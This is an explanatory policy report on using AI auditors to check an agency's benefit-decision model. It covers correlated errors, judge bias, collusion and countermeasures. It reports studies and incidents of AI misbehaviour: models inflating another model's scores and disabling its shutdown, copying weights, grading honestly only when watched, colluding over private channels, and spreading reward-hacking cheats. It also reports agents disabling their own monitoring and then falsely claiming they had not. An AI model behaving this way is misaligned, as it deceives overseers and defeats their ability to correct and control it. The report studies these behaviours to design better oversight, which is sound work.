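### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that, unlike the methods so far, doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. They show each model a statement and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. An OIG could do the same with "the file shows that the claimant can stand for six hours" and "the file does not show that the claimant can stand for six hours".

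After the researchers corrected for some models' tendency to say yes, contradictions of this kind accounted for 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted, depending on the data. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. For example, two systems that can't read scanned letters would both accept that the file contains no surgeon's letter and reject the opposite. The check also works only if exactly one of the two statements is true, which is harder to guarantee for medical evidence than for arithmetic.

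Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find some of the remaining errors. Given a false statement and a true one that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell to about 65% on kinds of data that the detector had not trained on, and to below 50% for some pairs of models. An OIG would need its own labelled claims to train such a detector, as well as access to the models' internals, which many suppliers do not provide.

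The experiments also had both models judge fixed statements. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may coincide more often when one model checks another's work, as an AI auditor does.

### A different kind of check

Using a different type of AI model for the auditor may not be enough to prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared these grades with people's.

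When the decision model Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for unrelated errors. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. An OpenAI model labeled some of the Decider's training examples, which is one way errors could pass between companies.

The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. An OIG could save money by having a decision model check every claim and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. But this gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers set the cut-off using the right answers. The decision model's confident errors never reached the language model, which would have repeated most of them.

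Some of these apparent errors may have come from incomplete instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human graders followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, an OIG could correct some shared errors with little effort by asking experienced examiners what they do that isn't in the manual.

A check that uses different evidence is more likely to catch errors that both models miss. In the back-injury case, a short conventional program could compare the hospital's list of documents with the documents the agency model opened. It would find the unread letter without assessing any medical evidence. Programs like this take staff time to write and maintain but cost almost nothing to run. They would not detect that the model gave the surgeon's opinion too little weight.

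Recalculating a benefit from the original figures also takes few resources, and it catches arithmetic errors and rules that the model applied wrongly. It can't catch a bad rule or bad data, so Robodebt's averages would have passed. Whoever programs the recalculation should work from the statute, because a program based on the agency's manual will repeat any mistake in it. Even then, the programmer could make the same mistake as the model, just as some programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes as each other while working separately.

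Outcome data can expose errors that rereading the file won't. An OIG could look at appeals that claimants won, or at people the model judged fit to work who had earned nothing a year later. Such outcomes don't prove that the original decision was wrong, but they help staff decide which files to read. The OIG would need agreements with other agencies to get the data, and would have to wait months for it. The studies described here compare AI models with one another, so they don't measure how much rules or outcome data would reduce shared errors.

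### What human back-checks add

People can phone the hospital, and they don't have the same trouble with scanned pages as software does. Their main drawback is that they are slow. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, 300 back-checks of randomly chosen unflagged claims would find about 12 faults, compared with about two if the systems' errors were unrelated. At half an hour each, the checks would take one person about four weeks. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out that the auditor misses most of the agency's errors, though people would have to check far more files when faults are rare.

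Human reviewers are not fully independent of the models either, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to be wrong about the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The calculation used only five topics, so it is weak evidence. But if doctors and examiners have long underestimated an illness, the models may have learned to do the same, and a back-check by another examiner would not reveal the error.

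### Planting the right errors

Planted faults, also called seeded errors, can give a badly misleading detection rate when the two systems' errors are correlated. In the running example, the auditor fails on 10% of all claims, so it would catch about 90% of faults planted in randomly chosen claims. But it would catch only 25% of the agency model's own errors, because it also fails on most of the claims that the model gets wrong.

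In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the reliability of a panel of AI judges depended on which answers in the key were reversed. They took ten judges' votes on 2,000 pairs of responses and reversed 20% of the answers, which turned some correct votes into errors. When they chose the answers using simple features such as a response's length, 90% of the verdicts with strong support from the judges were still right. When they reversed the same number of answers where a group of biased judges already favoured the other response, only 79% were right. The correlation between the judges' votes meanwhile fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its verdicts were less reliable.

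An OIG should therefore test its auditor on mistakes the agency model actually makes. It could give the model claims whose right answers are already known, such as cases carefully decided by senior examiners. It would then give the auditor the claims that the model got wrong and count how many are flagged, mixing in correctly decided versions of the same claims to check for false alarms. If the model erred on 5% of claims, 2,000 claims would supply about 100 mistakes, enough to estimate a detection rate of 25% to within about nine percentage points. Most of the expense would come from establishing the right answers for the 2,000 claims. Using denials that were overturned on appeal would cost less, but these over-represent claimants who had the energy or legal help to appeal.

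The same collection would let an OIG choose between vendors by results. If one auditor catches 25 of the 100 mistakes and another catches 45 with a similar number of false alarms, the second is the better choice, even if it did worse on faults that staff had invented. The OIG would have to repeat the test whenever the agency model or the auditor changed, since an update could make their errors more alike.

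This works only for faults that somebody has already found, and only if there are enough of them. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. Benefit decisions don't need to be as reliable as flight software, but if the agency model makes a certain mistake on one claim in 100,000, the OIG's 2,000 test claims will probably contain no example of it. The OIG then won't learn whether its auditor makes the same mistake.

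## Collusion, leniency and the spread of cheating between AI systems

An AI auditor that shares the agency model's errors misses faults. An auditor might also detect a fault and fail to report it. Collusion means that an auditor shields the audited party from a finding it should have reported, either alone or in coordination with that party. Experiments have produced both kinds in AI models, mostly in invented settings. No publicly known case involves a government's AI auditor, but governments have hardly begun to use such auditors.

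### Four explanations for a missing finding

Suppose an AI auditor passes a batch of denials in which the agency model never opened the surgeon's letter, although it has flagged the same fault elsewhere. It may favour decisions that resemble its own, or protect the agency model from the consequences of a bad report. The two systems may have exchanged messages. The auditor may also have read earlier cases in which somebody accepted unopened letters, and followed them. The audit report would look the same in each case, but an OIG could investigate by repeating the audit with one thing changed:

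| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor favours its own kind of work | Which model made the faulty decisions | It misses more faults by its own model or model family |
| It shields the other model | What the file says will follow from a bad result | It misses more faults when a bad result means withdrawal of the model |
| The two coordinate | Whether they can exchange messages | It misses more faults when they can |
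| It has copied a bad habit | Which earlier cases it can read | It misses more faults after reading cases where somebody accepted them |

If none of these changes makes a difference, the two systems more probably share an error.

The pattern of scores may also help distinguish shielding from bias. An auditor that shields a model only has to alter results that would otherwise fall below the pass mark, which could leave a suspicious cluster just above it. The false pollution readings in Gujarat similarly clustered just below the legal limit. An auditor that is only biased toward work like its own would tend to raise good and bad scores alike.

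### Judges that favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check one another's work against yes-or-no requirements. A program could verify each requirement, such as "no commas" or whether a piece of code passed a particular test. This is fairly close to checking a claim against exact rules. The researchers took the requirements that a model's work had failed and counted how often each judge passed them anyway. They then calculated

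(share of its own failures that a judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On the instruction-following test, nearly every judge's ratio was above 1, but the researchers could rule out chance for only two. The programming test gave clearer results, with ratios of about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

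GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It probably wrongly passed so few of the other models' failures that a modest number of mistakes about its own work produced a very large ratio. An OIG should therefore look at the number of missed faults as well as the ratio. If an auditor misses 100 of 1,000 faults by an unrelated model, a ratio of 1.5 means it would miss 150 of 1,000 by its own model.

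Some of this apparent favouritism may be shared error, because a model that misunderstood a programming problem may misunderstand it again when checking the solution. Pombal and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the judges, but that does not rule out this explanation. They also found a similar bias towards other models from the judge's own family. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

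Models also favor their own answers when quality is partly a matter of opinion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including one they had written themselves. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Neither the quality of the answers nor being told who wrote them explained the difference.

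Sceptics think many studies exaggerate the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about hard questions.

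Chae and colleagues designed an experiment in which no judge could recognise its own writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's picks without knowing whose they were. Seven gave their own picks higher marks on average. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the picks and the harshness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

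The researchers then labelled the chosen story elements "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges scored choices with the first label higher, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually made them. Choosing story elements is very different from auditing benefit claims, but an OIG loses nothing by keeping such labels out of its AI auditor's files.

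### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would protect another model when doing its job properly would lead to the other's shutdown. They used six scenarios at a fictional AI company, two of which were assessments. In the first, the model had to grade a year of financial results in which steady losses called for a C, which meant shutdown for the other model. In the second, it scored 20 of the other model's answers, too few of which were right to keep that model in use.

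Two more scenarios extended the scoring task. One gave the model access to the setting that controlled the shutdown, and the other compared how it behaved when told that people were monitoring it and when told that they were not. In the last two scenarios, the model had to move or delete files on a server that also held the other model's weights (its parameters). Nobody asked the model to protect anything. It learned about the other model from records of their past work together, which included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten.

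Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all eight models studied, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, protected another model in some way. Some raised a failing model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Some graded accurately only when they thought people were watching.

Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted model in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights to a different server in up to 97%. These figures don't measure false grading, so they can't be used to predict how often an AI auditor would falsify its findings. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, measured distorted grading as a shift from a baseline rather than as a share of false reports. It found that the models shifted their assessments in the other model's favour whatever their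 past relationship, and shifted them further if the two had worked well together.

The replication also looked at what else changes the behaviour:

- In one family of models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models generally protected others more, though not at every step. An OIG that buys a small auditor to save money should test for this.
- More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. It had no consistent effect in Kimi K3.
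- Four models protected a human employee who would be fired about as much as an AI model that would be shut down.

*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Potter and colleagues suggested this leniency might come from a general aversion to harming others, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The similar leniency towards people counts against solidarity. If the cause is an aversion to harm, an OIG might gain more by hiding the consequences of a bad report from its AI auditor than by hiding that the system being audited is another model. The OIG should also check whether the auditor is lenient towards officials.

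Unlike most of the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, on the grounds that the shutdown would be unethical and that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the OIG would know that it had no audit.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The replication's results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, its results also differed from those it had published. Google may have changed the model since then, so an OIG that rents its auditor would have to repeat any test for leniency.

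### Whether the scenarios are too artificial

Google DeepMind researchers raised a related objection in March 2026, shortly before the first version of the study appeared. They examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to prevent their own shutdown. According to Kahn, they found that the scheming depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. It nearly disappeared without such language, which businesses almost never use.

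Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language of that kind. The team also ran the file scenarios in two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's weights. This answers the objection about prompts, but the rest of the set-up was still unrealistic because the company, the trust scores and the shutdown rule were invented.

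Anthropic sensibly warns that failure rates from its own tests of this type are rough at best, because researchers search for scenarios that produce interesting failures. For the same reason, differences between models may only reflect which model the scenario happened to suit. The important questions are whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way there.

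An auditor of benefit claims would not normally see a trust score or read that its next finding will shut down another model. But OMB requires agencies to stop high-impact uses of AI that break its rules, and an auditor with those rules in its instructions could connect a bad report with the withdrawal of the agency's model. The scenarios are therefore good evidence that this kind of leniency can happen, though poor evidence of how often it would. An OIG could measure it directly. If its auditor flagged 160 of 200 known faults with no consequences mentioned in the file, and 120 of the same 200 with a warning there that the agency would withdraw the model, the threat of withdrawal would have reduced its findings by a quarter.

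### Private channels between agents

Coordination, unlike self-favouring or shielding, requires the audited model to act, and it needs some way to exchange information. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel and measured what changed. The agents worked in teams on tasks such as scheduling meetings, allocating software jobs and transferring hospital patients.

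The researchers knew what each agent would earn from every possible choice. They could therefore calculate its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage over the rest of the team is

(average regret of the other agents) − (average regret of the pair)

An AI judge separately scored the pair's messages for signs of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues then compared both measures with those from teams that had only a public channel:

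| Instructions to the pair | Models whose advantage rose | Models whose messages looked clearly more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise your joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. The figure of 11 only weakly supports that conclusion. If the channel made no difference, about half of the models would still show some rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The figure of 15 is much harder to explain by chance, but those agents had instructions to favour themselves.

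The more useful finding for an OIG is that messages often did not match actions. Some pairs planned to collude and then made ordinary choices, while others gained an advantage without writing anything the judge found suspicious. An OIG that relied on reading the messages between an auditor and an agency model could therefore make false accusations and miss real collusion. It would be safer to audit the same claims with the channel open and closed and compare how many faults the auditor missed.

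None of these agents was auditing another. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of extra communication from the effect of secrecy. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims much more reliably than pairs without it. An AI auditor would hold a similarly powerful position, since the agency model's other checks may depend on its verdict.

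### Cheating that spreads through shared records

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another without any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with designs and predictions fixed in advance and about 20,000 agents in total. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct answer could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could therefore fail the test or report it.

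Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. How often it cheated depended heavily on what it could see of its teammates' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
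| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. An OIG that measured only the reviewer's detection rate would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Even when agents had no teammate's work to copy, one sentence saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests made 30 of 68 cheat. Agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest work can't, which may explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

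In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments that changed only a label, because some problems lead to more cheating than others. On those problems, an agent and its neighbours would both be more likely to cheat even if neither influenced the other. Cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

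Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so an OIG should not choose an auditor by brand based on this evidence. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

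False proofs also spread through a shared library of accepted work in a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that after 37 genuine solutions, the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

At least one serious case has occurred outside an experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. It adds that agents probably discovered the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the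 board's own influence is unclear.

In a benefits agency, the agency model might cheat by closing a difficult claim as abandoned. If the AI auditor passes the closure and other agents read that pass in a case history, one missed fault could lead to many more. The usual calculation of an auditor's value, coverage multiplied by detection rate, omits these further faults.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

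An auditor can also miss a fault because an agent has interfered with the records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine programming. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told the user it had left the monitoring in place.

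OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard on the task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the agents were helping each other or protecting another model, so it would be wrong to call this collusion. The practical result for an OIG would still be much the same, because part of the log would be missing.

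The false denial shows why an OIG shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether its monitoring works. A simple program on the OIG's computers could raise an alarm whenever records stop arriving. It could also send a harmless test event through the agency's system every hour and check that the event appears in the log.

### Which countermeasures have been tested

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods people have long used to prevent collusion into penalties, rewards for those who confess or report, monitoring, changes to market structure, and governance rules, and suggests an AI version of each. Most of these AI versions are proposals, and the tests the paper cites mainly involve simulated markets rather than audits. It also warns that two models with similar training can appear to be coordinating when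 they are not.

**Hiding the audited model's identity** has some experimental support, because Chae and colleagues showed that a label alone can change a verdict. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing models' names from everything that a supervising model reads. But a model can sometimes be identified without its name. Chae and colleagues could tell which of ten models had picked a set of story elements 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even though the models had written no text. The medical judges' bias also did not depend on being told whose answer was whose. Removing names is therefore worth doing mainly because it takes almost no effort.

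Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared records instead of trusting their messages. An OIG can forbid direct messages, but its auditor still has to read what the agency model writes. The office could give the auditor the original documents and the action log, and reveal the model's explanation only after the auditor has recorded a verdict. No one has tested whether this order protects against collusion.

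Rotation prevents human auditors from getting too close to the people they audit. An OIG can get part of this benefit with AI auditors by starting each audit with an empty memory. In the peer-preservation experiments, models were more protective of models they had cooperated with well, though they also protected those they had worked with badly. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

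Switching the auditor to another company's model goes further. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which more varied models colluded less, but nobody seems to have tested rotation with AI auditors. The auditor's detection rate would have to be retested after every switch, so switching might be practical once a year but not every month.

Random, unannounced checks can deter officials and suppliers but not the model itself. The better reason to check a model without warning is that some models graded more honestly when they thought people were watching. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues make a similar theoretical case for random, private tests, because developers can concentrate on whatever a public test measures.

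Random back-checks are good at exposing an auditor that often shields a model. If people back-checked 1% of its decisions, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shielded denial if there were 300, but only an 18% chance if there were 20. For a million claims, they would have to check 10,000 files, which would take about three people a year. One suspicious pass would not prove collusion, so the OIG would have to repeat the audit with the changes described earlier.

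Penalties are harder to transfer to AI. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which price-setting programs, which learned from each penalty, stopped colluding almost entirely once the penalty was high enough. A supplier could retrain an AI auditor in a similar way, but Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that the model might learn to stop mentioning the behaviour rather than stop doing it. Idowu and colleagues also propose rewarding agents that report others, but warn that agents might file false reports to earn the reward. This would be a problem for OIGs that already have too many false alarms.

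Separate reporting lines have better evidence behind them, and the timing of a report matters. When an honest agent in Vaid's experiments warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet contain an accepted cheat, and 82% if it did. About 24% of the agents in the DeepMind study warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the false proofs. An AI auditor's warning should therefore go straight to someone at the OIG who can have the agency suspend the process before the disputed decision enters a record that other agents use. Vaid also suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. If an agency did this, the OIG would need to keep its own copy as evidence.
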